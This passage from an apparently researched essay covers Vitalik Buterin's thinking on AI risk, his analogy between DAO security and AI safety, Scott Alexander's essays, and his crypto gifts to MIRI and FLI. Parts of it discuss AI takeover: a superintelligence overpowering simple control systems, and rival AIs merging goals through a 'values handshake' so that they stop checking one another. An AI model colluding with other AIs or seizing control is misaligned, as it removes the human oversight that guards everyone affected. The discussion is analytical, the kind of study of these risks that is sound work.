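| AI cooperates | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips |
| AI defects | 0 lives, 3 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Humans save another billion people, and the AI gains a paperclip. So both defect, and a billion people die who would have lived if both had cooperated.

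Buterin's solution is for each agent to determine whether the other is "virtuous", then cooperate if it is and defect if it is not. Virtuous agents can then cooperate with each other without letting cheats exploit them. Following the economist David Friedman, he argues that people already do something like this, because constantly faking honesty is hard and others often notice. He calls this kind of cooperation superrationality.

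He concluded that a virtuous agent always does at least as well as any other, but this is true only if it never misreads anyone. If the outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and a virtuous agent reads its partner correctly with probability *p*, independently of what the partner does, it can expect 1 + *p* points against a virtuous partner. An agent that always defects can expect 3 − 2*p* against the same partner, so the virtuous agent does better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If half the agents in a population always defect and partners meet at random, *p* has to be above three-quarters. If nine in ten always defect, it has to be above about 92 per cent.

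So much depends on how readable the agents are. Buterin thought large companies had made agents harder to read, since a marketing department can smile sincerely while another department dumps toxic waste. A DAO, by contrast, publishes its code. It might be run by futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal that people vote on a measure of success and betting markets then pick the policies most likely to raise it. Buterin (2014) had explained the idea to Ethereum's readers in *An Introduction to Futarchy*. He argued that a futarchy that maximizes human lifespan would behave very differently from one that maximizes paperclips, even if the same people ran it, and that outsiders could see which they were dealing with.

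He called these "crazy ideas" and did not claim they were more likely right than wrong. He also noted that they probably could not fund public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contribute. Superrational agents punish cheats by excluding them, and nobody can be excluded from a public good. Safety from an AI takeover is a public good because it protects reckless companies along with careful ones. Ethereum's security has the same problem. Harrison found that at one point in November 2026, three projects of the Security Alliance, whose volunteers help victims of crypto thefts, had raised $206 towards a goal of $370,000.

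In the 2016 essay, Buterin also drew on the "values handshake" from Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, written in about 2012. In the story, a newly built superintelligence reasons that an older one probably exists and will destroy it. It simulates this older brother and learns that he had the same fear when he woke, because he could not know he was the oldest. Each would therefore gain from a promise that the stronger will protect the weaker's values. Some pairs might go further and both adopt the average of their goals. Buterin wrote that this had been science fiction, but that DAOs run by futarchy "can actually do this".

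A reader of the story objected that the outcome depends on the agents' goals. A machine that values every extra paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half. Alexander's later version, quoted in LessWrong's *Values handshakes*, mostly avoids this problem. The merged goal reflects each side's strength, so an AI with a 60 per cent chance of winning a war gets 60 per cent of the weight. A paperclip maximizer's expected share is then the same whether it fights or merges, and merging saves the resources a war would use up.

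But two AIs that merge their goals also stop checking each other, and their deal need not include humans. Bostrom would count the result as a step towards a singleton. The handshake is therefore dangerous as well as useful for someone who hopes that competition among many AIs will keep any one of them from taking over.

### How far the likeness goes

The DAO is an awkward example of a simple system controlling clever people, because its simple rules failed and other clever people rescued the money by overruling them. Paul Dylan-Ennis, a lecturer in Dublin, told The Block that the episode exposed the "repressed truth" that, with enough agreement, the people behind a blockchain can overturn its record. In Buterin's terms, the rescuers and the attacker all had an IQ of 150, and the code helped mainly by giving the rescuers time. Nobody could have rescued the money from an attacker with an IQ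 of 6000.

The rescue also weakened the promise that DAOs can bind themselves to their code. A miner who opposed the fork complained in *Contracts, Code, and Complexity* that they had accepted the risk of losing ether, but not "third-party adjudication". On this view, blockchain contracts exist so that two parties can trust a commitment. If a large enough majority can rewrite the record, an agent reading a DAO's code also has to guess what the DAO's community would do in an emergency.

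Blockchain incentives work on participants who are numerous, roughly matched, and interested in money, whereas a superintelligence might be alone, far stronger than anyone else, and indifferent to losing a deposit. Even ordinary participants can defeat a well-designed scheme if one of them can make a credible enough promise. A week after his essay on superrationality, Buterin described such an attack, which a LessWrong user shared as *The P + epsilon Attack*. Suppose miners earn 25 bitcoin for honest work, and an attacker promises 25.01 to anyone who helps him, payable only if his attack fails. His helpers earn slightly more than honest miners if the attack fails, and honest miners lose their reward if it succeeds. Everyone therefore does better by helping, so the attack succeeds and the attacker pays nothing. Smart contracts make his promise credible, just as they do a promise to cooperate.

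The comparison fits better if many AIs compete than if one pulls ahead. The AI researcher Beren Millidge called these scenarios "AI polytheism" and "AI monotheism" in a December 2025 talk at the Post-AGI Workshop. With many rival systems, designers could perhaps have them check one another and pay them to be honest, as blockchains do with people. Buterin later told Wiblin, his interviewer at 80,000 Hours, that a sudden enough leap might let whoever made it "take over everything".

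Blockchains have begun to face cleverer opponents than Buterin had in mind. In September 2026 the blockchain Harmony decided to close and move to Ethereum, saying that the threats from "state actors and AI agents" were too great, as Harrison (2026) reported in *Harmony shuts down over AI fears*. By late November thieves had stolen billions of dollars of cryptocurrency within a few weeks, in a wave of attacks that Harrison attributes partly to AI. This makes Buterin's "live experiment" more relevant to AI safety than it was in 2016, though the results so far are not encouraging for the defenders.

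About five years after the essay appeared, Emerson Spartz of Nonlinear reposted it on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He called it important but little known, and offered $100 for any post that applied crypto ideas to existential risk and got at least 25 upvotes. In the short LessWrong discussion, one reader doubted that AI safety has to involve a simple, inflexible system, since nobody is obliged to give an AI a fixed goal. Another replied that the simple system was humanity, as a superintelligence would see it. On that reading the comparison of IQs still holds, but the analogy is weaker because people, unlike most deployed contracts, can change how they respond.

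Other readers were more interested in how an AI might use cryptocurrency. A program can hold and spend it without the identity documents that banks require, and could use it to hire people. One commenter called crypto a tool for turning intelligence "directly into financial power", but was unsure how much this mattered, because a superintelligence might hijack the ordinary financial system just as easily. Another reader thought crypto's experiments with voting and funding public goods could help with AI risk if it is partly a coordination problem. None of them discussed what Buterin considered his main lesson.

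### Several teams instead of one

That lesson was decentralization. Buterin advised AI researchers to have different teams build different pieces redundantly, so that if one team overlooks a mistake, another will probably catch it. Ethereum already did this, with separate teams writing programs to run the network in Go, Java and Rust. At the hard fork, all three programs produced the same new record. If one had contained a serious bug, its record would probably have differed from the others and people would have noticed.

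He has kept to this idea. In February 2026 he wrote that perfect security is impossible because a user's intent is "an extremely complex object" (Okoth, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Explains How Crypto Can Protect Users*). He proposed that users express what they want in several overlapping ways, and that the system act only when these agree. In his view, a language model could supply one of the checks but should never be the only one.

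Redundancy helps less when the teams make the same mistakes. In Buterin's list of early Ethereum bugs, the flaw that sank The DAO also appears in a token from Maker, a separate project. AI companies that train similar systems on similar data could easily make the same mistakes too.

Buterin's 2016 argument was more about error than tyranny. A single careful group building the first superintelligence might mean well and still overlook something, and nobody outside the group could catch the mistake. Whether having more teams reduces the risk depends on what they do. If three teams check one system, and each independently misses a fatal flaw 10 per cent of the time, all three miss it once in a thousand. If three teams each build their own system, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a takeover, the chance of at least one takeover is about 27 per cent. An Ethereum program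 can protect itself from another team's error by rejecting the bad block, but Buterin had not yet proposed a way for one AI developer to reject another's mistake.

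## What Buterin took from rationalist writing, and what he said about AI before 2023

Buterin's 2016 essay drew on one of Scott Alexander's short stories, but he later described a much larger influence. In November 2026, during a dispute over whether careful companies should race to build AI, Buterin wrote that Alexander's moral ideas of the 2010s had "deeply imprinted themselves" on him and become a cornerstone of his philosophy. He named three blog posts, *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization*, *I Can Tolerate Anything Except The Outgroup* and *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. The posts are about how to treat people one believes to be wrong, not about AI. Buterin took from them a version of the Golden Rule, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

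### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

Alexander's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017) replied to two writers who had given up on persuading people with facts alone after the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump. Tim Harford wanted engaging documentaries, and Nathan Robinson wanted more rhetoric and emotional appeal. Alexander objected that the other side can use these too. A health agency can make a moving film about a smoker who got lung cancer, but a tobacco company can make one about how tobacco-funded research saved a man whose cancer came from asbestos.

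He calls such methods symmetric weapons, because they work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. Violence is the plainest case, since bad people punch as hard as good ones. An asymmetric weapon works better for those who are right. His example is logical debate between two people who have chosen to talk, respect each other and accept that they may be mistaken. Under those conditions, the side that is right should be able to produce better evidence. LessWrong now has a reference entry for the term, and Ravid's *Asymmetric Weapons* traces the term to this essay.

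Alexander agrees that antifascists would probably beat fascists in a fight today, but only because they would have the bigger army, since most people have already rejected fascism on its merits. Fighting adds nothing to that advantage and may reduce it, because it favours whoever is more ruthless. People who rely on symmetric weapons alone can at best "win by coincidence", as when one party has the better speaker that year.

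Alexander uses a parable to explain why people who are wrong would agree to a method that favours the truth. A psychiatrist, Sally, has a patient who believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. She can't force him to take medication, because he is an important politician and could have her committed. She suggests that they both take it, and he agrees because he thinks it will cure her. Half the time, Sally is the one who recovers. Each side accepts the fair procedure because each expects to be vindicated by it.

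Alexander qualified his argument, admitting that the ideal conditions for debate may never occur and that debate works very slowly. He also thought people should use symmetric weapons when their opponents will, and said he would shoot Stalin if he had the chance, but he warned against mistaking this for a long-term solution. Because the essay does not rule out force, it gives Buterin weaker support than he might like for opposing a plan to win an AI race. In a follow-up, Alexander wondered whether debate on some questions leads people away from what cultural evolution has taught them.

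### Cooperation without an enforcer

The earlier essay, *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* (Alexander, 2014), deals with the more basic question of why anyone should hold back when that might mean losing. Alexander was arguing with an activist he calls Andrew Cord, who thought that in an important fight one should lie, insult and silence people if it works, because the enemy will do the same regardless.

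Alexander answers by describing a series of bargains. Catholics and Protestants wreck their country by killing each other, so they agree to stop. Then each side bans the other's worship whenever it controls the government, until they agree to stop that too. He thinks a norm against malicious lies would be another such bargain.

Governments enforce the first two bargains, but nobody could enforce the third. Alexander suggests two ways such norms survive anyway. People who cooperate with other cooperators form communities pleasant enough that outsiders want to join and will follow the rules to get in. Other norms just seem to appear, which he calls "divine grace" to remind himself that he does not understand it. When Alexander lived in Ireland, a Christian friend thought his support for abortion rights made him partly to blame for killing millions of babies, but still invited him to dinner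 and did not poison the food. He adds that punishing the occasional cheat seems to help.

He also argues for restraint because one may be wrong. As a young man he thought transgender people were making it up, but as a liberal he left them alone and got angry at those who bothered them. When he later decided he had been badly mistaken, he had done them little harm. His way of forming beliefs had, as he put it, "failed gracefully", and anyone who expects to be wrong about important things should want the same. A singleton founded on a mistake would not fail gracefully, which was also one of Bostrom's worries about singletons.

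Alexander concedes that restraint works only where there is already a certain level of civilization, since Jews who resisted the Nazis nonviolently did badly. His examples of successful restraint also involve people who will meet again and can hurt one another. Rival AI companies are in roughly that position, but an AI strong enough to take over would not be. His argument is therefore a better guide to how developers should treat each other than to whether anyone can trust the AI they build.

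### Checking the memory against earlier texts

Buterin was 32 when he described these essays as formative. He was trying to show that Alexander had abandoned his own principles, which gave him a reason to stress how much the essays had once meant to him. The dates also do not quite fit an influence in his teens, since he was about 20 when the first two posts he names appeared and 23 when the third did. If Alexander was already his hero as a teenager, it was because of something else. Buterin had certainly read both Alexander and Yudkowsky by his early twenties, because his essays of 2015 and 2016 borrow from them.

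Buterin was expressing similar ideas at the time. In the three-hour interview *Vitalik Buterin on effective altruism, better ways to fund public goods* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he explained why free speech matters. He said that good ideas can win only where people do not suffer for publishing an idea for reasons unrelated to its merit, so private companies that censor can do the same kind of damage as governments. He could have got this from Alexander, whose blog he mentions in the interview, but his example came from his own life. A moderator of the main Bitcoin forum on Reddit had removed posts that supported bigger blocks, and Buterin thought this had helped to split the Bitcoin community in half.

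In 2026 he returned to the same quarrel to show how two sides can both be right and still destroy each other. Perhaps he learned this from Bitcoin and found the words for it in Alexander's writing.

A year before the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin told Conversations with Tyler that epic films and books had misled him when he was much younger by making the world look like a fight between good guys and evil orcs. He preferred the eighth *Star Wars* film because its villains had conflicts of their own. He wanted more stories about how political and economic systems fail "without anyone being literally Hitler."

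### What he said about AI in 2018 and 2019

AI risk never comes up in Cowen's 2018 interview with Buterin. The only mention of AI is Cowen's remark that Twitter's dominance is not due to the quality of its AI. Buterin had given money to MIRI the year before, so the omission probably reflects Cowen's questions more than Buterin's concerns. Still, it shows that an interviewer could then talk to him at length about technology and the future without thinking of him as someone worried about AI.

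He sounds like a rationalist in other ways. When Cowen asked him whether P equals NP, the open problem of whether answers that are easy to check are also easy to find, he said he would bet 90 per cent against it. Cowen also asked why there were so few prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. Buterin blamed regulation and the difficulty of moving money around, which he hoped cryptocurrency would reduce. But he conceded that amateurs might find most questions dull, and without amateurs, professionals have little reason to take part.

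Buterin said much more about AI in the 80,000 Hours interview. He called the risk of a superintelligent AI killing everyone in pursuit of some other goal "plausible enough to be concerned about", but did not give a probability for it. He had also asked Wiblin to estimate the existential risk from all causes combined. Wiblin said more than 10 per cent and less than 90, and Buterin said that seemed about right.

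He was clearer about how AI compared with other dangers. He thought the public greatly overrated the danger of nuclear war. In his view, it might kill a billion people, mostly by breaking supply chains, but billions would survive and could recover within decades. He was optimistic even about nuclear winter, because humanity has already shown it can warm the planet. He was more afraid of anything that could kill everyone before people had time to respond. He said the benefits of blockchains would not matter "if the world gets blown up by an AI".

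Buterin talked only about research when discussing who should deal with the danger. He was glad that a small group had started early, because much larger groups would one day take up the problem and could build on its work. Wiblin described two schools. MIRI worked on the theory of future systems that might look quite unlike existing ones, while others tried to make present-day machine learning safe. Buterin wanted both. He pointed out that the theoretical models often assumed an AI with a well-defined goal, and asked what would happen if people "just basically keep on improving GPT-2", OpenAI's language model of that year, until it could act like a human and then do a bit better. Today's leading models did grow out of that approach.

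He had also become more cautious about his 2016 comparison between AI safety and blockchain design. AI safety now seemed to him the harder version of the problem, because designers would face a single agent instead of many, and things could go wrong faster and be harder to stop. He still hoped designers could get good results from simple systems by setting clever agents against each other. When Wiblin asked how soon general AI might arrive, he gave no date but said he would compare the progress from chess to Go and image recognition with the distance that remained to human intelligence.

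Buterin was friendly to the rationalists and effective altruists but did not accept everything they believed. He had brought AI-safety researchers to an Ethereum conference to run workshops, and said he could imagine working on the problem himself. But he thought some supporters of new decision theories treated them as magic, and he still doubted that such theories could get public goods funded. As an outsider, he also found it hard to tell serious researchers from overexcited idealists, and he noted that even MIRI had its critics. He said effective altruism had not reached far beyond San Francisco and the technology industry, and had not worked out its relationship to politics. His 2026 complaint that AI thinkers in the Bay Area had shifted to a "small-coalition" outlook is a harsher version of the same criticism.

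AI-safety ideas had also changed his mind about futarchy, or government by betting markets. He told Wiblin he had not realized a few years earlier how hard it would be to set the goal. If markets chose health policy to raise average life expectancy, somebody could propose killing everyone likely to die young, and the proposal would pass. The cancer-curing AI in his 2016 essay illustrates the same problem. He now preferred to combine markets with another form of government, such as voting.

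He had already proposed something similar for social media in a 2018 post that Alexander came across in 2021. According to Scene Wiki's *Vitalik*, Alexander explained the scheme using his own blog as an example. An upvote is a bet that he will not ban a comment, and a downvote is a bet that he will. He rules on a random sample of the heavily downvoted comments, and the bets pay out accordingly. If the bets come to predict his rulings well, software can remove the other comments he would probably ban. Thousands of people would share the work, and one person's judgement could be used to moderate a site as big as Reddit. Alexander liked the idea so much that he wondered why Buterin had not extended it to courts.

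### Trust in small groups

Buterin came closest to discussing who should control a dangerous technology in 2019, when Wiblin asked him about biology. A nuclear bomb is very expensive to build, but he could imagine people one day printing a biological weapon. If that danger became bad enough, he thought the only two stable outcomes were a totalitarian world government that inspected every advanced supply chain or a world where people no longer lived in cities.

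The first outcome resembles the surveillance that Bostrom described in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published the same year. The second is Buterin's own idea. He calculated that 7.6 billion people spread evenly over the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land would live 51 to the square kilometre. He said that at that density, nuclear bombs would be a less cost-efficient way of killing people than hiring samurai with swords. Disease would also spread less easily, although he admitted that insects might carry a more advanced one around the world. Wiblin doubted that people would give up the economic rewards of cities. Buterin answered that they would have a private incentive to leave, though he expected panic along the way.

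The proposal is whimsical, but it shows that he was looking for a way to make people harder to kill without surveillance. He offered no equivalent for AI, and distance would be poor protection against a machine that could act everywhere at once.

Buterin already clearly distrusted small groups' control over money and computer networks. He told Cowen that one man, Jihan Wu, controlled pools with 42 per cent of Bitcoin's mining power. Bitcoin's users were trusting Wu and another operator, Wang Chun, not to join forces and take over the network. Buterin thought the two were probably nice enough, or at least self-interested enough, not to do it, but he still saw this as the kind of trust in institutions that the technology was supposed to make unnecessary.

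He applied the same caution to his own organization. The Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, protected its funds with seven keys. Any one key could move up to 1,000 ether a day, but larger amounts required four.

He worried that somebody could buy the participants in a system even when there were many of them. A smart contract could pay 0.01 ether to anyone who voted for a certain party, and whoever funded the contract would then control an election with millions of voters. He had therefore designed a voting system in which people cannot prove how they voted even if they want to, so a buyer cannot know whether they voted as agreed. He often wrote about collusion on his blog in these years, and *On Collusion* is among the posts Wiblin and Harris recommended with the interview.

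Buterin also did not want to split up everything. In a blog essay on decentralization that he summarized for Cowen, he added a third sense of the word to the two described earlier. A system is logically centralized if it has to remain one thing. English is an example. No one person controls it, but speakers who depart too far from it will not be understood. A blockchain is another, because everyone has to share one history. He thought this kind of centralization was good. It is close to the mildest singletons on Bostrom's list, in which a shared code takes the place of a ruler.

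Wiblin asked whether decentralization might be a mistake, since perhaps people are bad and the best anyone can do is hope for a central authority with the right people in charge. Buterin said such criticisms were "definitely worth worrying about". Because people differ in expertise, he was considering ways to find expert opinion instead of averaging everyone's, though he also saw the disadvantages of technocracy. In 2019 he preferred to spread power but was open to argument. Neither interviewer asked him to apply that preference to AI.

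### Public statements in 2022

By 2022 he was expressing his sympathies with rationalists more openly. On 23 June he tweeted that he wanted to make the world more like dath ilan, the parallel Earth of Yudkowsky's fiction (Locke, 2022, *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin bashes ultrawealthy for buying ‘wasteful zero sum crap’*). He complained that the very rich bought superyachts when they could be improving the world. Dath ilan also has an order of Keepers, who guard dangerous knowledge from everyone else. Buterin was not necessarily endorsing them, but he evidently still considered dath ilan a good model.

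In the second half of the year he gave an interview about his philanthropy, which the interviewer shared on the Effective Altruism Forum. The notes to the interview, *Vitalik on science, his philanthropy and effective altruism*, list AI as an existential risk alongside nuclear weapons, biology and war. They also link to *The Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's series arguing that AI could make this century the most consequential in history. When the interviewer asked for his favourite resource, Buterin recommended 80,000 Hours.

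He made his bluntest statement about AI in June, when he shared Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* and a follower suggested that a third world war was the bigger risk. Slashdot's *Are Unfriendly AI the Biggest Risk to Humanity?* quotes his answer: such a war might kill one or two billion people, mostly by disrupting food supplies, but "a bad AI could truly kill off humanity for good." The news report that Slashdot summarized presented this as a claim that unfriendly AI was the biggest risk of all, although he had compared it only with war. He had made almost the same comparison in 2019, so he already held much the same view before Yudkowsky's essay.

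In the remarks that Slashdot quotes, Buterin agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger but did not mention the pivotal act that Yudkowsky thought was needed to avert it.

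## Crypto gifts to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute

By the time Buterin shared *AGI Ruin* in 2022, he had given more than $5 million to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and had given FLI joke cryptocurrency that raised about a hundred times as much. He knew roughly how much MIRI was getting. He had never asked for the tokens he gave FLI, and by his own account he misjudged what they would raise by a factor of at least 20.

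### Crypto money at MIRI

MIRI received its first large cryptocurrency gift before Ethereum existed. In January 2014, MIRI (2014) announced that Jed McCaleb, the creator of the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox and of Ripple, had given it a large amount of XRP, then the second most valuable cryptocurrency. This was more than a small nonprofit could sensibly hold, so MIRI offered to sell some to its supporters. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) valued the gift at $525,000 on the day it arrived. By late March, MIRI had sold about a quarter of the XRP for $227,000. At that rate, the whole gift would have brought in about $900,000. Buterin, who was still trying to get Ethereum built, is not among the large donors MIRI named for that year.

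The same review helps explain why crypto mattered so much to MIRI. MIRI's staff had asked donors of more than $3,000 how they first came across the institute. Of about 35 who answered, 21 had found it through Yudkowsky's blog posts and four through his Harry Potter fan fiction. MIRI found it very difficult to raise money from anyone who had not already read a lot about rationality, effective altruism or AI risk. Rising crypto prices made some of the existing readers rich, but probably did little to help MIRI raise money from anyone else.

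In May 2017 an anonymous Ethereum investor gave ether worth $1.01 million, which MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) called its largest donation to date. In December, as crypto prices soared, MIRI held a fundraiser that brought in $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice its most ambitious target. About two-thirds of the money came in cryptocurrency. The largest gift, ether worth $763,970, came from Buterin near the end of the fundraiser. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) gives a figure $1,000 higher, presumably because of a typo. In 2017 as a whole, MIRI raised $5.8 million, about 42 per cent of it in crypto, and spent just under $2.1 million.

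MIRI used its new wealth to hire researchers and engineers, but it had been withholding more and more of its results since early 2017. Buterin had advised AI researchers in 2016 to have several teams check one another's work, and he was now helping to pay for work that other teams mostly could not see. He may not have known about the withholding when he gave in 2017, but it was public by late 2018, and in 2021 he gave almost six times as much.

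That gift came during another crypto boom. MIRI announced two donations in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*. The anonymous investor from 2017 had given 3,001 MKR, the voting tokens of the MakerDAO project, which MIRI had sold for $15,592,829. The investor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of this a year until the end of 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. Buterin had unexpectedly sent 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, the day before the announcement.

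MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, last updated in November 2021, credits Buterin with $5,411,216. Subtracting the 2021 gift leaves $1,033,057, which is consistent with MIRI's remark that he had previously given over $1 million. Subtracting the 2017 gift as well leaves about $269,000. The list counts matching funds that a donor's gifts attracted, so this remainder could be other gifts, matching funds or both. It probably did not come from the large matching offer of December 2017, because other donors had used that up within two weeks.

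Buterin's 2017 gift to MIRI cannot have been the $2.4 million that some websites report, because adding his 2021 gift would make nearly $6.8 million, well above his listed total. Somebody may have confused his gift with the $2.5 million that all 358 donors gave together. Even at the correct figure, only the anonymous investor and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to effective altruism, had given MIRI more than Buterin by 2021.

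### Half the supply of a joke currency

Shiba Inu (SHIB) began in 2020 as an imitation of Dogecoin, a joke cryptocurrency. Its pseudonymous founder, Ryoshi, issued a quadrillion tokens and sent about half of them to Buterin's public Ethereum address. Buterin had not agreed to this and could not have prevented it, because anyone can send tokens to any address.

Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest*, explains the gift as marketing. The makers could advertise that Buterin owned half the supply and hope the coin would become the next Dogecoin. They also assumed he would never sell, which would leave buyers competing for only the other half. Other coin-makers copied the tactic. When dog coins became a craze in spring 2021, prices rose sharply, and at the peak his unrequested tokens were worth around $13 billion on paper.

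Buterin expected a crash and wanted to get out first, but he kept the key to the address offline. An Ethereum key is a secret number of up to 78 digits. Malwa recounts that Buterin called his stepmother in Canada and asked her to go to his closet and read out a 78-digit number, which he then added to another number on a piece of paper in his backpack. Splitting a key this way is sensible because, if one of the two numbers is random, a thief who finds only one of them learns nothing about the key.

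He sold what SHIB he could for ether and began giving money away on 12 May. Some effective altruists who invested in crypto had been trying to reach him that week with suggestions, though they were unsure afterwards whether they had made any difference. The main gifts of that month were these:

| Recipient | What Buterin sent | Value at the time |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, which recommends charities for the global poor | 13,292 ether | about $55 million |
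| MIRI | 1,050 ether | $4.4 million |
| Charter Cities Institute | 500 ether | about $2 million |
| CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid fund | 50 trillion SHIB and 500 ether | over $1 billion on paper |
| Methuselah Foundation, which funds research on ageing | another meme coin | about $330 million on paper |
| FLI | SHIB | about $666 million on paper |

SHIB's price fell by about a third when the news spread. Some holders were furious, but most of Buterin's tokens never reached the market. On 16 May he sent about 410 trillion SHIB, nominally worth $6.7 billion, to an address nobody has the key to, destroying 90 per cent of what he had left. In a note attached to the transaction, he promised the remaining tenth to a charity that also tried to prevent large-scale loss of life, but with a longer-term outlook, a description that fits FLI. He also asked coin-makers not to give him tokens, or power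 over their projects, without his consent, because he did not want that kind of power.

In 2026 Buterin recalled splitting his remaining SHIB in half between CryptoRelief and FLI. He did divide the tokens he gave to charity roughly this way, but they were only about a fifth of those he had received.

### From paper value to cash

The paper value of a large holding is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. That price may come from a few small trades, and a large sale would push it down. Much of the trading in SHIB went through automated pools on Ethereum, whose pricing formula can make the drop severe.

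A common kind of pool holds two currencies and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose one holds 100 ether and 1 million tokens, so that a token costs about 0.0001 ether. Someone with 10 million tokens has 1,000 ether on paper. If they sell everything at once, the pool will hold 11 million tokens, and it must keep 100 ÷ 11, or about 9.1, ether for the product to stay the same. The seller receives the other 90.9 ether, less than a tenth of the paper value. They can get much more by selling a little at a time, if new buyers push the price back up between sales.

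Kris Marszalek, the chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, gave CryptoRelief much the same advice, telling Fortune that the market was too thin to absorb 50 trillion tokens and that the fund should sell slowly to avoid a panic. CryptoRelief could not tell how many dollars it would end up with. Buterin's later claim that he expected FLI to raise only $10 million to $25 million is therefore believable, even though he made it when he had a reason to play down his support. That range would be between 1.5 and 4 per cent of the paper value.

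FLI raised far more, but reports disagree about how much. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From Future of Life Institute After $500M SHIB* (2026), a news story carried by a crypto exchange, gives nearly $500 million as the total for FLI and CryptoRelief together. Malwa has FLI alone raising roughly $500 million and CryptoRelief managing something similar. FLI's tax returns, which the news organization ProPublica collects in *Future Of Life Institute*, allow a check:

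| FLI, in millions of dollars | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions received | 0.5 | 670.5 | 0.02 |
| Loss on assets sold | 0 | 123.6 | 90.0 |
| Expenses, including grants | 0.5 | 16.1 | 379.0 |
| Net assets at year end | 2.4 | 537.1 | 11.6 |

InfluenceWatch puts the face value of Buterin's gift at $665.8 million, nearly everything FLI received in 2021. If all of FLI's loss on sales that year came from his tokens, they brought in about $542 million. FLI started the year with $2.4 million and ended it with $537 million.

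The $500 million must be the amount FLI raised on its own. If the two charities had raised that much between them in roughly equal shares, FLI would have had about $250 million. But FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* reports that it gave $372.7 million to charitable organizations the following year, 2022, when it also lost $150.8 million on investments.

Some of that money was lost before FLI could use it. FLI still held much of it in investments at the end of 2021, and in 2022 crypto prices fell steeply and share prices also fell. FLI's spending in 2021 and 2022, including grants, plus what it had left afterwards, comes to about $407 million. The gift, worth $666 million on paper, therefore gave FLI roughly $400 million to use, which is still at least 16 times what Buterin says he expected.

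The half a billion dollars that FLI received is a poor measure of how much Buterin worried about AI or how far he trusted FLI, because he thought he was giving it only $10 million to $25 million. By that measure, FLI's gift in May 2021 was larger than MIRI's $4.4 million but smaller than the $55 million for GiveWell, which mostly directs money to health and poverty programmes. FLI's share was also not only for AI, since the plan it had shown him covered biological and nuclear risks too.

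### What FLI did with it

In 2020, FLI spent $469,000, paid its directors nothing, and relied largely on volunteers. Buterin's gift was, on paper, more than a thousand times its income of the year before. Few people outside FLI knew how large the gift was until Bordelon (2024) reported it for Politico in *AI apocalypse*. By then, FLI had about two dozen employees in the United States and Europe.

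FLI used some of the money to create the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety, which pay students' tuition and give them a stipend and a research budget. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023), the first class had eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher. FLI's other grants that year included $1 million each for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Foresight Institute, which promotes beneficial technology. Outside the field of AI, it gave $1.1 million to Wise Ancestors, a group that works with Indigenous communities to sequence the genomes of wild species.

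The five grants that FLI highlighted in its 2022 annual report total $3.7 million, or 1 per cent of the $372.7 million it gave to other organizations that year. FLI reported spending $4.4 million on its own activities, so most of Buterin's money evidently went elsewhere.

The money seems to have gone to related bodies that now hold it for FLI. InfluenceWatch notes that FLI claimed an income of $624,714 for 2023, but its tax return shows contributions of $4,874,714. The difference of exactly $4.25 million is suspiciously round for ordinary donations. The gap was much wider in 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes an income of about $85,000 and says the endowment covered the rest of the year's spending, while the tax return shows $21.1 million in contributions. FLI had only $1.2 million of its own at the start of 2024, so the endowment must have been held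 elsewhere. Most likely, FLI moved it out in 2022 and has since received some of it back as donations. Its 2023 accounts also list money owed to and by "related parties".

Charities often keep an endowment in a separate body, and nothing in these figures suggests misuse. But the figures make it hard for an outsider to tell how much of Buterin's money is left or who decides how to use it.

FLI spent $17.4 million in 2024, including about $8.4 million on grantmaking, $5.3 million on policy research and advocacy, and $2.1 million on education and outreach. It gave the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million to study how AI affects nuclear, biological and cyber risks, and gave $1.85 million to a new academic association for safe and ethical AI. FLI also took part in a funding round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which would build safeguards into computer chips, and funded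 six proposals for global institutions to govern AI, including a "CERN for AI" and a Global AGI Agency. Buterin would probably prefer the chip research to a global agency, though much would depend on who controlled the chips.

### CryptoRelief and Balvi

The other half of the donated SHIB went to CryptoRelief, which the Indian crypto entrepreneur Sandeep Nailwal had set up during India's second wave of Covid. CryptoRelief also sold its tokens for far more than Buterin expected, and it spent part of the proceeds on medical infrastructure in India. In early 2022 it agreed to return $100 million to Buterin, who wanted to fund riskier Covid research faster than a relief organization could.

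He did this through Balvi, a fund he started for the purpose. Balvi has supported open-source work in areas including vaccines, testing and cleaner indoor air, on the principle that anyone should be able to use or improve the results. Other crypto donors have helped with his open-source work. In summer 2025 Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the exchange Binance, announced a $10 million gift. U.Today's *Shiba Inu Dev Corrects Vitalik Buterin on SHIB Donations* (2025) reports that when Buterin posted about CryptoRelief that week, a SHIB developer, Kaal Dhairya, sarcastically reminded him where much of its money had come from.

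The same joke currency funded both of the approaches Buterin later contrasted. He chose defensive projects himself through Balvi, while other people made the choices at FLI, and he came to dislike some of them.

### The break of March 2026

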